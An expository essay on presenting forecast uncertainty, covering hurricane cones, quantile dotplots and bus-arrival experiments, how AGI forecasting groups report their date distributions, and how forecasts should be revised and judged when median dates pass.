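A density curve is a smooth version of the yearly curve in the first section, and it peaks at the most likely year. Probabilities are harder to read from it because the reader has to judge areas under the curve by eye.

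Reading a probability off a cumulative curve only requires judging a height, but many people have never seen such a curve. *When (ish) is My Bus?* (Kay, Kola and colleagues, 2016) cites a 1987 study in which Ibrekk and Morgan showed people several graphs of weather forecasts. People needed training to use the cumulative curves and had particular trouble finding the mean, which the curves don't mark. Trouble finding the mean matters less for AGI, because a forecast that includes "never" has no mean.

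An interval bar is the simplest of these graphs, but it contains the least information. A longer bar means more uncertainty, not a more likely event, because the bar's width does not represent a probability (*Decoupling Judgment and Decision Making*, 2023). The bar also doesn't show how the probability is spread inside it. *MetaExplorer* (2023) cites many studies in which people misread intervals, and in the temperature experiments described earlier, some people took the ends of a bar for the day's actual high and low.

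### The hurricane cone

The best-known cone is the one the US National Hurricane Center has published since 2002. According to *Misinterpretations of the “Cone of Uncertainty” in Florida* (Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2007), forecasters at the time drew a circle around each predicted position of the storm's centre, with a radius equal to the average error of the previous ten years' forecasts, and joined the edges of the circles. A thin black line down the middle showed the predicted track.

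The storm's centre stayed inside the forecast cone only about two thirds of the time. All storms in a season had cones of the same width, so the width did not indicate how large or strong a particular storm was.

Hurricane Charley showed how dangerous a misreading could be. For more than a day in August 2004, the black line marking the storm's forecast track ran over Tampa Bay. At 2 pm on 13 August a new forecast moved the line about 100 miles south, and less than two hours later Charley struck Punta Gorda with winds of 145 miles per hour. The town's county had been inside the cone for four days, but many residents stayed. In a later survey, 31% of people in the highest-risk zones along that part of the coast said they had evacuated, compared with 53% in similar zones around Tampa Bay. About half of those who stayed said they would have left if Charley had seemed likely to hit them directly.

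Broad and colleagues also describe people who thought they were safe because they were just outside the cone, the same mistake readers made with the Bank of England's charts. Their evidence comes from interviews, newspapers, surveys and public comments, and they do not claim the graphic caused anyone to stay. People decide whether to leave partly from official orders, transport and past experience of storms.

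Experiments have since confirmed that many people misread the widening cone as a growing storm. Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr showed 179 students either a cone or a map with many possible storm tracks (*Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, 2017). Of those who saw the cone, 70% said that it showed the hurricane growing, compared with 39% of those who saw the tracks. Only 39% of the cone group said that the forecasters became less certain about the path over time, which is what the widening means. In an earlier experiment by the same group, people who saw a cone expected more damage at a later point on the storm's path, while people who saw separate tracks expected less.

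Separate tracks may cause a different error. In a second experiment, Padilla and colleagues asked participants which of two oil rigs would suffer more damage, always placing one exactly on a track. They concluded that people may give too much weight to a single track, although the tracks are only a sample of where the storm could go.

Removing the black line from the hurricane forecast cone may not stop people from focusing on it. When the US National Weather Service asked the public about a version with only the dots along the track, one person said they had joined the dots in their head. Of the 962 respondents, 540 preferred the original. They had chosen to take part, so they may not represent the public. The cone remains in use, and for 2026 the National Hurricane Center added storm watches and warnings for inland areas.

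Marking the median AGI date with a bold line could create the same problem as the black line. If a band has a sharp edge, people may also rule out the dates beyond it.

### One outcome at a time

A hypothetical outcome plot is an animation in which each frame shows one outcome drawn at random from the distribution. For the invented forecast, the frames might show 2028, 2033, 2027, "never" and 2026. More likely dates appear more often. The plot also has no edge that viewers could mistake for a limit on the possible dates.

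Hullman, Resnick and Adar tested hypothetical outcome plots, which are animations that show one possible outcome per frame, in 2015. According to Kay and colleagues, people estimated probabilities more accurately for some tasks with these plots than with error bars or violin plots, which show a density curve as the width of a shape. The study focused on how reliably one quantity exceeds another. An AGI forecaster could use the plots for a similar question, such as whether AGI will arrive before a new power station opens. Each frame would show a possible date for each event, and viewers could count how often AGI came first.

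The animation takes time to watch, and a short look gives a rough answer. If a viewer watches *n* random frames and counts those in which AGI arrives by the end of 2027, the typical error in the estimated probability is:

√(0.31 × 0.69 ÷ *n*)

That is about 10 percentage points after 20 frames and still about 5 after 100. The format also doesn't work in a printed newspaper.

Witt and Clegg (2021), in *Dynamic Ensemble Visualizations to Support Understanding for Uncertain Trajectories*, tested moving hurricane tracks. People who saw the tracks thought a larger area was at risk than people who saw a cone did. The tracks could correct the belief that everyone outside the cone is safe, but they could also lead people to overestimate the area at risk.

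### Twenty dots for a bus

Kay and colleagues designed the quantile dotplot so that people could count its dots like the frames of an animation but take in the whole graph at a glance on a phone. To make one with 20 dots, they divide the distribution into 20 shares of 5%, put a dot at the middle percentile of each share (2.5%, 7.5%, 12.5% and so on) and stack dots that fall close together. The stacks have roughly the shape of the density curve. Because the percentiles are fixed, the same forecast always produces the same picture, which would not be true of 20 random draws.

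A rider can use the dots to choose how much risk to take. Someone willing to miss the bus one time in ten counts two of the 20 dots from the left and gets to the stop by the time shown by the second dot.

In the experiment, 541 people, 90% of them users of a bus app, answered questions about realistic forecasts. In one scenario, they wanted coffee while waiting for a bus and had to estimate the chance that the bus would arrive within ten minutes. After a short tutorial on each, everyone used four graphs: a density curve, 20 dots, 100 dots and a row of 50 thin stripes. The table shows the spread (standard deviation) of the answers when the true chance was 50%.

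| Graph | Scatter in the answers |
|---|---|
| 20 dots | 11 percentage points |
| 100 dots | 13 percentage points |
| Density curve | 13 percentage points |
| 50 stripes | 16 percentage points |

People did best with 20 dots, but only by about two points. The likely reason is that people can recognise a group of up to about five objects without counting, and the stacks were rarely taller than that. With 100 dots, they probably gave up counting and judged the area, as they would with a curve.

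People were also more confident in their answers with the 20-dot graph, and it was the only graph where greater confidence went with smaller errors. On average, they slightly overestimated the probabilities with every graph. Kay and colleagues suspect that the long right tail of bus arrival times caused this. AGI forecasts also have a long right tail, so they could produce the same bias.

The main drawbacks of the dots are that people find them less attractive and don't know what they mean. Participants gave the density curve 66 out of 100 for visual appeal and the 20 dots 43. In a pilot for *From Delays to Densities* (2024), people unfamiliar with dotplots found them fuzzier than density curves. In a second pilot, which began with an explanation, people ranked dotplots as more concrete than density curves. A newspaper that prints a dotplot should therefore explain it.

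### Paid decisions about when to leave

Someone can read a probability correctly and still make a poor decision with it. For this reason, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, paid people according to how well they chose. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) cites research in which the best graphs for understanding the size of an effect were not always the best for making decisions.

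Their analysis covered 408 people in the United States, recruited online. Each saw one of ten displays and decided 40 times when to go to the bus stop. After every choice, the computer drew an arrival time at random from the forecast and told them what had happened.

In one of the three stories, people earned 8 coins for each minute of television at home and 14 for each minute at brunch with friends, and lost 14 for each minute at the bus stop. Leaving a minute later was worth 8 + 14 = 22 coins. Missing the bus meant about 30 more minutes at the stop and 30 fewer at brunch, which cost roughly 30 × (14 + 14) = 840 coins. It was therefore best to be at the stop once the chance of the bus coming in any given minute rose above 22 ÷ 840, or about 2.6%. The best choice depended on the early tail of the forecast, so the most likely arrival time alone was a poor guide.

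Fernandes and colleagues scored each choice by the payoff it would earn on average, as a share of the best possible. This kept lucky and unlucky buses out of the score. By the last of the 40 choices, these were the main results:

- **50 dots** did best, at 97% of the best possible payoff. That was 5 percentage points more than people achieved with a single arrival time and no uncertainty (with a 95% interval of 2 to 8 points). Their choices were also more consistent.
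- **The cumulative curve** did nearly as well, and better than the density curve and the interval bar, which many designers consider simpler.
- **20 dots** came close behind.
- **Text** gave one probability, such as an 85% chance that the bus would arrive at a stated time or later. The versions with 60% and 99% did almost as well as 20 dots, but the version with 85% was little better than no uncertainty at all.

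The cumulative curve in this experiment sloped downwards. It showed the chance that the bus had not yet come, because riders mainly want to know whether they can still catch it. The same curve for the invented forecast would show a 69% chance that AGI has not arrived by the end of 2027 and a 38% chance that it has not arrived by the end of 2030. This format may suit someone who wants to know how long they have to prepare.

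The uneven results for text are a reason for caution about publishing a forecast as a single sentence, such as "a 62% chance by the end of 2030". Such a sentence helps people whose decision depends on that probability, but others cannot work out the one they need. Fernandes and colleagues saw no reason to expect that 60% or 99% would always work better than 85%. Text did prevent most misreadings in the temperature experiments, so a dotplot with a sentence of explanation might combine the advantages of both, but neither bus study compared this combination with a dotplot shown without any introduction.

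Fernandes and colleagues also made versions of each display with and without the most likely arrival time, and people in their pilot made similar decisions with both. This is more encouraging than the hurricane evidence, perhaps because people who ignored the uncertainty lost coins and soon noticed.

### The invented forecast as 20 dots

Applying the same rule to the invented AGI forecast gives these dots:

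| Period | Dots | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | ● | 1 |
| 2026 | ●● | 3 |
| 2027 | ●●● | 6 |
| 2028 | ●●● | 9 |
| 2029 | ●● | 11 |
| 2030 | ● | 12 |
| 2031 to 2035 | ●●●● | 16 |
| 2036 to 2050 | ●● | 18 |
| Later than 2050 or never | ●● | 20 |

A reader can count six of the 20 dots by the end of 2027, or 30% (the exact figure is 31%), and twelve by the end of 2030, or 60% (exactly 62%). The tenth and eleventh dots both fall in 2029, so the median does too. Someone who will accept a 10% risk of being unprepared can count two dots from the left to get 2026.

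Readers can't tell from the dots which year is most likely, because 2027 (16%) and 2028 (13%) both have three. After the confusion over AI 2027, a forecaster might consider that an advantage. The dots do show the revision that moved ten percentage points from 2028 and 2029 into the distant future, because each of those years loses a dot and the period from 2036 to 2050 gains two.

On a real graph, the forecaster should give every year the same width. If the four dots for 2031 to 2035 shared one column, it would be the tallest, and readers could mistake those years for the most likely. With equal widths, the dots fall in 2031, 2032, 2033 and 2035, leaving 2034 empty. Readers might then rule out 2034, although it has a 3.6% chance in the forecast, much as people may underestimate the risk to places between the storm tracks. The last two dots need a separate box because "never" can't be plotted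 on a time axis.

### What the bus studies leave open

None of these experiments used an AGI forecast, and reading one is probably harder than the task in the bus studies. Bus riders think in minutes and have waited for many buses. In the second study, either the bus or another one always came eventually, so nobody had to interpret a dot that meant "never".

Practice may matter most. People who used the best displays improved by about five percentage points over the 40 choices, while people without uncertainty information hardly improved. People shown 50 dots also finished about five points ahead of people shown no uncertainty information, so much of the benefit may have come from practice with feedback. Someone who sees an AGI forecast once in a newspaper gets no practice or feedback.

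The bus forecasts were also correct by design, since the computer drew each arrival time from the distribution on the screen. Participants were therefore right to trust the dots. Nobody knows whether an AGI forecaster's distribution is accurate, and a neat graph could make people trust it too much.

The bus study may understate the value of showing the spread. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023) points out that every forecast in it had a different mean, so a perfectly rational person who knew the full set of forecasts could have worked out each forecast's whole distribution from its mean alone. This isn't possible with AGI forecasts, because forecasters with the same median can have very different spreads.

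Researchers could test these graphs before AGI arrives. They could show people the invented forecast in different formats, ask for the chance of arrival by the end of 2030, and compare the answers with the forecast's 62%. They could also pay people for imaginary decisions about when to retrain or how much to save, and score each choice by its average payoff under the forecast, as Fernandes and colleagues did for the bus.

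## How AI forecasting groups present their distributions

Groups that forecast AGI usually publish a range of possible dates, but they highlight different numbers. The forecasting site Metaculus highlights a median. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money market on the same event, highlights a mean. The AI Futures Project shows separate medians for three authors who disagree.

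The Forecasting Research Institute reports the answers of its expert panel, LEAP, and AI Impacts has drawn curves from its surveys of AI researchers. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets visitors change the inputs to Tom Davidson's model of how AI could take over economic work.

In the table, the Metaculus figures are from the second half of 2026 and the Manifold figure is from April 2026.

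| Group | Headline | Spread | Event | Main thing missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (August 2026 chart) | November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 | 10th and 90th percentile for each author | Full automation of coding, if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible | The chance without that condition |
| Metaculus | 8 November 2030 | 26 March 2028 to October 2036 | Public announcement of the first general AI system | A label for the range |
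| Forecasting Research Institute | "By 2050" | 2039 to 2065, in the text below | Most of the panel agreeing that AGI exists | The condition, which the heading omits |
| AI Impacts | 2047 for all tasks, 2116 for all occupations | A curve for each, with a narrow band | Machines able to do the work better and more cheaply | How far the researchers disagree, in numbers |
| Epoch AI | A summary of 10,000 simulations | Differences between the simulations | Automation of all productive tasks | Any allowance for mistakes in the model |
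| Manifold | 2036.38 | None beside the headline | Same as Metaculus | The median and the spread |

### What the ranges cover

In its list of questions, Metaculus puts a range in brackets after the median but doesn't explain it. The page for *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has a small table in which the outer dates are the 25th and 75th percentiles, so the range covers only half of the crowd's probability. The exact day in the headline also looks much more precise than any forecast of AGI can be.

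The AI Futures Project's ranges are 80% intervals. Its chart in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives these dates for an AI that can do all of a leading AI company's coding:

| Author | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

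The three authors nearly agree about how soon this could happen, with 10th percentiles within five months of each other, but their 90th percentiles are up to 40 years apart. A chart of only the medians would show a gap of about two years and hide the much larger one at the 90th percentile.

The update states the condition in the sentence above the chart and names the event in the chart itself. The AI Futures Project's home page shows its team's distributions for the full automation of software engineering, but the caption names only the event and gives no condition. The graph also has a bracket marking the timelines of the five plans in AI 2040. Some visitors may mistake it for the forecast's range, since many people in the temperature experiments described earlier misunderstood what a bracket on a forecast meant.

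AI Impacts' 2023 survey has two headline dates 69 years apart. Adamczewski looked at 20 academic articles that cite the survey and found that six reported only the earlier date, which is for tasks, one reported both, and the rest reported neither. Adamczewski concluded that a single headline number will spread whatever the authors do, and proposed combining the answers to both questions. The combined forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

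Combining the answers prevents readers from picking the date they like, but it also hides how strongly the wording affected the researchers' answers. Adamczewski recommends quoting the 20% and 80% dates instead of the median. For readers who want something simpler, he suggests saying that full automation is "most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103". This leaves out the 40% chance that it happens earlier, later or never.

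### The middle forecaster and the pooled forecast

A group that collects forecasts from many people can combine them by taking the median of everyone's dates, which gives the middle forecaster's view. It can also average everyone's probabilities for each year into a pooled distribution and take the median of that. The two dates can be far apart when forecasters disagree sharply.

Suppose Ann is sure AGI will arrive between 2027 and 2030 and gives each of the four years a 25% chance. Ben expects it between 2031 and 2080 and gives each of those 50 years a 2% chance. The median of two numbers is halfway between them.

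| | Ann | Ben | Median of their dates | Pooled distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | May 2027 | End of 2035 | September 2031 | October 2027 |
| Median | End of 2028 | End of 2055 | Mid-2042 | End of 2030 |
| 90th percentile | August 2030 | End of 2075 | April 2053 | End of 2070 |

The median of Ann's and Ben's medians is mid-2042, which Ann thinks is impossible and Ben thinks is early. The pooled median is the end of 2030, because Ann puts all of her probability on dates up to then and her forecast is half of the pool. The pooled 80% interval is 43 years wide instead of under 22, and it covers both the chance that Ann is right and the chance that Ben is. Taking the median of their dates makes them appear to agree on a date in between.

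Both methods are valid. The median of the dates describes a typical member of the group, while the pooled distribution is what someone should believe if they trust Ann and Ben equally and know nothing else.

LEAP reports medians of the experts' answers, while AI Impacts averaged the researchers' probabilities. LEAP's 2050 and AI Impacts' 2047 are therefore less comparable than they look, even apart from their different definitions. A phrase such as "the median expert" can also mislead. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert on its panel of 339 expects AI to use 7% of American electricity by 2030 and to assist in 18% of working hours. These are the middle answers to two separate questions, and possibly no single panellist gave both.

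Adamczewski compared the two methods on the AI Impacts data. In every case he examined, taking the median gave a more concentrated forecast than averaging, with lower probabilities in the early years and higher ones in the late years. The effect was strongest for the automation of all occupations. Many researchers put the chance of that by 2100 close to zero, many others put it close to 100%, and few gave answers in between. The averaged forecast for all occupations does not reach 80% until 2843.

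Adamczewski chose the median for his own version, mainly for convenience, and said he had very low confidence that this was an improvement. He was much more confident about changing the band around the curve. AI Impacts had drawn a 95% confidence interval for the average, which shows how much the curve might have changed if the survey had sampled different researchers. With a large sample, that band is narrow even if the researchers disagree completely. A casual reader could mistake it for the range of expert opinion, but a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire graph.

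His replacement shades the middle half of the individual forecasts. For automation by 2048, that band runs from a 1% to a 60% chance. AI Impacts had instead drawn a few dozen individual curves picked at random, which represent the disagreement fairly but are hard to summarize in a sentence.

### Where the scale ends

A question that asks for a date needs a last date, but forecasters may think the event could happen later or never. If the form doesn't accept those answers, forecasters have to assign that probability to the years it does accept.

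The invented forecast from the first section gives AGI a 92% chance of arriving by the end of 2050. If a website accepted no later date, the forecaster would have to scale that 92% up to 100%. The cut-off would move the median only five months earlier, from August to March 2029, but it would move the 90th percentile nine years earlier, from mid-2048 to mid-2039.

Metaculus leaves the upper end of its AGI question open. In early 2025 the question's table had a separate row for dates after 2199, and the crowd gave it a 1.7% probability. This displays the tail well, although the row combines "never" with "in 300 years". LEAP handles the tail by asking a separate question about how likely the event is before 2100.

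AI Impacts turned each researcher's three answers into a full curve by fitting a gamma distribution, a standard lopsided shape with a long right tail. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a report on another survey of machine learning researchers, points out that a fitted gamma curve assumes the probability eventually reaches 100%, which excludes the possibility that a milestone is never reached. The fitted curve can also differ from the researcher's own answers. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Adamczewski found that a more flexible distribution fixed such cases but hardly changed the combined result.

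The end of the scale matters most on Manifold, because a mean depends on how far away the latest dates are. The market's scale ends at 2100. If the invented forecaster put the last 8% of the probability there, the mean would be September 2036, seven years after the forecaster's median. If the scale ended in 2200, the mean, and so the headline, would be September 2044, eight years later, without any change in the forecaster's beliefs about this century.

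Manifold's 2036.38, or May 2036, is about five and a half years later than the Metaculus date for the same event. Manifold's figure is a mean, Metaculus's is a median, and the two are from different months. Without Manifold's median, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from bettors expecting AGI later than forecasters do.

### Median inputs and simulated medians

Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project both let visitors experiment with a model. Visitors can move a slider to see which assumptions a date depends on, which a median or range cannot show. METR notes that the AI Futures Project's model has 33 inputs, and that changing one of them could move the forecast for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. That input controls whether the length of task AI can complete grows faster than exponentially.

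A single run with every input at its median gives a date quickly. *GATE*, a newer model from Epoch AI, gives 2034 for AGI this way, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). For its summary of 10,000 simulations, Epoch AI instead draws the inputs at random. The single run can give too early a date when delays add up, as the two-stage project in an earlier section showed. Setting an input to its median can also remove an outcome that has a chance below 50%.

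A small model from the AI Futures Project's August update makes this easy to see. It has three inputs, and these are Kokotajlo's medians:

- AI currently doubles the speed at which engineers at AI companies write code.
- The gain over working without AI doubles every five months.
- AI can do all the coding once it makes the work 20 times as fast.

The gain is now 2 − 1 = 1 and has to reach 20 − 1 = 19. That takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the model gives May 2028.

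Suppose, for illustration, that the trend has a 30% chance of stalling permanently before AI can do all the coding, and that otherwise its doubling time is equally likely to be four, five or seven months.

| What happens | Chance | Coding automated | Chance by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 4 months | 23.3% | January 2028 | 23.3% |
| Doubles every 5 months | 23.3% | May 2028 | 46.7% |
| Doubles every 7 months | 23.3% | February 2029 | 70% |
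| Stalls | 30% | Never | |

The median doubling time is still five months, and the trend is more likely to continue than to stall. A single run with a five-month doubling time and no stall gives May 2028, as before. The median of many runs is February 2029, nine months later, and the runs also give a 30% chance of "never", which the single run omits.

The first input shows how much judgement goes into such a model. Kokotajlo treated a speed-up of 1.04 times, from a METR study, as roughly a lower bound, while a survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4 times. With the other two inputs unchanged, the lower figure puts automated coding in spring 2030 and the higher one in September 2027.

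### Model output and the forecaster's own view

The median of many simulations still depends on the model being right. Epoch AI acknowledges this by describing its simulations as showing what is most plausible under the model. The AI Futures Project goes further and publishes each author's all-things-considered forecast, which adjusts the model's result.

In December 2025, Lifland made large adjustments to the model's forecasts in both directions. With his inputs, the model's median for automated coding was late 2030. He moved it to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain mistakes and a shortage of training data might slow progress. He also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. But for AGI he chose a date a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model left out how AI could help in designing and making computer chips and in the wider economy.

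The model's median for AGI was more than five years after its median for automated coding, while the gap in Lifland's own forecast was two and a half years. A visitor who saw only the model's output would have thought that Lifland expected automated coding to arrive sooner than he did, and AGI to take much longer to follow.

Other authors trust the model more. In August 2026 Kokotajlo moved its date for automated coding only one month earlier. Halstead thought the model was too confident. With his inputs, it gave a 70% chance of automated coding by January 2030, which he lowered to 60%.

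Lifland has some reason to think such adjustments are worthwhile, because he later judged that his own 2030 date for a superhuman coder looked more accurate than the earlier date from the AI 2027 model. But these adjustments are judgements, so visitors cannot test them by moving a slider. The most useful display would lead with the author's own view and show the model's result beside it, so that visitors can see the size of the adjustment. The August chart leads with the authors' own views and labels them as such in its title.

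### Whose settings load first

Most visitors to an interactive page probably don't change its default settings. When the AI Futures Project launched its model in December 2025, the page used Lifland's inputs by default. Newspapers then reported the resulting dates as Kokotajlo's.

A commenter on the launch post on the AI Futures Project's own blog was also confused, and praised the authors for moving their median for automated coding from 2027 to 2031. One of them, evidently Kokotajlo, replied that his own median had moved only to about 2029 and that he and Lifland preferred different settings.

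In January 2026, after the newspaper articles, the project made Kokotajlo's inputs the default in its model. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the two authors' earlier medians for automated coding as late 2029 and early 2032. A visitor who returned after the switch could therefore have found a date about two years earlier, even though the model was the same and neither author had changed his mind.

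Switching the default to Kokotajlo's inputs made the page match what the public expected, since he is the best-known author. The problem remains because the page still has to load one author's inputs first. In August, Kokotajlo's median was the earliest of the three, and his 90th percentile was about 20 years earlier than Halstead's and 40 years earlier than Lifland's. The default now hides most of the late tail that his colleagues consider plausible.

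The page's second default is the method for estimating when AI will be able to do all the coding. Since August the model has had three methods, based on the speed-up of engineers' work, AI companies' revenue and the length of task AI can complete. Visitors first see the version based on the speed-up and have to choose the others from a menu, while the authors' own forecasts start from a weighted mixture of all three. The three methods gave similar dates for Kokotajlo, so this default matters less than the first one, at least for now.

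A graph of all three authors' curves, like the one in the August update, would make it unnecessary to choose one. If a page has to open with a single date, the author's name should be next to it rather than in a corner note, as it was on the original page.

### Whether old forecasts stay visible

Readers need to know when a forecast was made, because they may not otherwise notice that it is out of date. Davidson's model gave 2040 for AGI with his original inputs, but *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that newer data moves the result to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

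The AI Futures Project keeps the most detailed record of the six groups. It saves dated copies of each author's forecasts and has published a history of their medians, starting in 2018 for Kokotajlo and 2021 for Lifland. Kokotajlo's median for AGI fell from about 2070 to 2027 by the end of 2022, then rose to December 2030 by January 2026. The fall was much larger than the rise, so looking only at the change since 2025 could give the false impression that he keeps postponing AGI.

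Some of the early points on the graph are reconstructions. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave human-level AI a 30% chance by 2040, and Lifland later guessed that this meant a median of around 2070. The graph also joins forecasts of different events in a single line. The November 2020 entry is a forecast of a "point of no return", and the November 2023 entry is about the automation of remote jobs. Lifland says where each number came from, so readers can check.

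Between early 2025 and the second half of 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus's AGI question moved seven months later, from April to November 2030. Over the same period, the middle half of the distribution narrowed from eleven and a half years to eight and a half, because the early end moved later and the late end moved earlier. A record should include this spread, since the median alone would not show that the crowd had become more confident. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so its median can move because different people have taken part, even if nobody has changed their mind.

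In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the previous summer about how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale devised by Nate Silver. It compared only the 264 experts and superforecasters who had answered both times, so any change in the results cannot be due to a change in who took part. The experts' average rose by 0.2 levels and the superforecasters' by 0.39, and 74% of the participants stayed within one level of their first answer. If the institute repeats its AGI question, the same comparison could show whether the median changed because people revised their forecasts or because different people answered.

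## When the median date passes or moves

If AGI has not arrived by a forecaster's median date, that is an outcome the forecaster gave a 50% chance. The forecaster will then name a later date, which can look like an excuse. Whether it is one depends on how far the date moves and why.

### How far the date should move

Suppose that August 2029, the median of the invented forecast from the first section, arrives without AGI, and that the forecaster has learned nothing else. Half of the probability was on dates that have now passed, so the forecaster has to scale the other half up to 100%. The new median is the date that divides this half equally, which is the old 75th percentile, August 2034. The median moves by five years although the forecaster has not changed their mind about anything.

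The same method works for any other date. If 2027 ends without AGI, the 31% probability that the forecast gave to AGI by then is ruled out, leaving 69%. Half of that is 34.5%, so the new median is the date when the original cumulative probability reaches 31 + 34.5 = 65.5%, which is the end of 2031.

| No AGI by | Median from then on | Wait until the median |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 (original forecast) | August 2029 | 4.6 years |
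| End of 2025 | October 2029 | 3.8 years |
| End of 2026 | June 2030 | 3.4 years |
| End of 2027 | December 2031 | 4.0 years |
| End of 2028 | October 2033 | 4.8 years |
| August 2029 | August 2034 | 5.0 years |

The wait until the median date gets shorter at first but then grows, because the most likely years have passed and only the long tail is left. Every date in the table follows from the original forecast, even though a critic could say in 2029 that AGI is always five years away. If someone gives AGI the same 10% chance of arriving each year, their median is always about six and a half years away.

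Readers can check a revision against the original distribution if the forecaster published all of it, but not if they know only the old median. If the invented forecaster gives 2034 as the new median in August 2029, the passing of time explains the whole change. If they give 2045, it explains only five of the 16 years, and they should explain the other 11.

### What counts against a forecaster

A forecaster who can never be wrong tells people nothing. The blog post *this one quick trick will allow you to become a star forecaster* (2020) quotes Dario Perkins's joking advice to give every dramatic event a 40% chance. If the event happens, the forecaster can say they gave it better odds than anyone else, and if it doesn't, they can say they never called it likely.

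One way to compare two forecasters is by the probability each gave to what happened. If a forecaster's median date passes without AGI, they had given that outcome 50%. A rival can have given it at most 100%, so the evidence favours even the most confident sceptic by at most two to one. Someone who had found the two equally credible should still give the forecaster at least a one in three chance of having the better view. If the 90th percentile date also passes without AGI, the evidence can favour the sceptic by up to ten to one.

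Forecasting contests often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The table compares the invented forecaster, who gave AGI a 31% chance by the end of 2027, with someone who gave it 90%.

| Chance given for AGI by the end of 2027 | Score if AGI does not come by then | Score if it does |
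|---|---|---|
| 31% | 0.31² ≈ 0.096 | 0.69² ≈ 0.476 |
| 90% | 0.90² = 0.81 | 0.10² = 0.01 |

The 90% forecaster scores more than eight times as badly as the 31% forecaster if AGI does not arrive. If it does, the 31% forecaster scores much worse, even though they warned that it could well happen.

Forecasters also get their best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes 31% and says so expects an average score of about 0.214. Saying 90% would worsen it to about 0.562, and saying 10% to be safe would worsen it to about 0.258. The score also shows the weakness of the 40% rule over many forecasts. If only five of 100 dramatic events happen, someone who said 40% every time averages 0.17, while someone who said 5% averages less than 0.05.

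*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, an exploratory post, suggests comparing a forecaster's actual score with the score their probabilities imply. Someone who gives 100 separate events a 31% chance each should average about 0.214. An average of 0.30 would mean that about 54 of the events had happened instead of 31. The comparison is useless for a single event, because the score can only be 0.096 or 0.476. The post also warns that it is hard to show a significant difference even between two forecasters.

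Repeated misses in one direction are stronger evidence of biased medians than one passed date. If a forecaster's medians are sound, each outcome is equally likely to come before or after its median, so five in a row would all come later only about 3% of the time. This calculation assumes that the outcomes are independent, but five forecasts about AI progress can all miss for the same reason, in which case their evidential weight is closer to that of one miss than five.

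### How people judge a forecast afterwards

Many people judge a forecast by which side of 50% it was on. If a forecaster gave rain a 70% chance and it stays dry, they call the forecast wrong. Brogan (2022) explains in *Wrong-Side-of-Maybe Fallacy, Load Theory, Luxury Beliefs, & More* that the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified this habit. By this standard, the forecaster who gave AGI a 31% chance by the end of 2027 predicted that AGI would not arrive by then.

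In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019), 258 people imagined acting on a financial adviser's forecast that a share price was "unlikely" or "likely" to rise substantially, or had about a 20% or 70% chance of doing so. They rated the adviser's credibility at 6.97 on average when the more likely outcome happened and 3.92 when it didn't. Some of that drop is reasonable, since a 70% forecast gets a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. But even if an adviser is perfectly calibrated, events they give a 70% chance will fail to happen three times in ten.

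Forecasters lose less credibility when an unlikely outcome occurs if they have used numbers. Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2019), in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, told people that an expert had called an event "unlikely" or given it a 20% likelihood, and that the event had then happened. In their first experiment, which involved 291 people and a forecast of a volcanic eruption, the expert lost credibility in every format, but most with the word alone and least with the number alone. People also rated the number as less incorrect. When the number appeared in brackets after "unlikely", the expert still lost significantly more credibility than with the number alone.

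In a second experiment, in which 243 people saw a forecast of either a flood or a forest fire, "10–30% likelihood" protected the expert's reputation about as well as "20% likelihood". A third experiment, with 246 people, found no significant difference between that range, a narrower one and the single number. The format didn't clearly affect people's willingness to evacuate or how much they would pay for insurance, so the benefit was mainly to the expert's reputation.

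Jenkins and colleagues tested only forecasts that seemed wrong afterwards. Collins and Mandel found the same advantage for numbers when an unlikely event happened, but an advantage for words when it didn't, because "unlikely" then looked like the better forecast. The format made no difference for likely events. A forecaster who writes "31%" instead of "unlikely" may therefore look better if AGI arrives by the end of 2027 and worse if it doesn't.

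The outcome a forecaster mentions also affects how people judge the forecast. The psychologists' abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Observers expect forecasters to show high confidence* (2015) reports that people trusted a forecaster who gave a team a 70% chance more than one who gave it 30%, and assumed that the analysis was more thorough. In seven experiments, Yeung's *Framing effect in evaluation of others' predictions* (2014) found that people rate a prediction more highly if its wording matches the outcome, even when they have seen both wordings and agreed that they are logically equivalent. If AGI doesn't come by the end of 2027, "a 69% chance of no AGI" will probably look better than "a 31% chance of AGI". Forecasters can avoid choosing between these wordings by giving both chances.

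People treat the ends of a forecast range as the border between right and wrong. *The boundary effect* (Teigen, Løhre and Hohle, 2018) reports an experiment in which one geologist gave a 50% chance that floodwater would extend 4 to 7 km, and another gave a 90% chance that it would extend 2 to 9 km. Both forecasts could have come from the same distribution. The water then reached a distance that only the wider range included, such as 8 km. The 248 participants rated the correctness of the narrow forecast at 3.17 and the wide one at 6.06 on a scale from 1 to 7.

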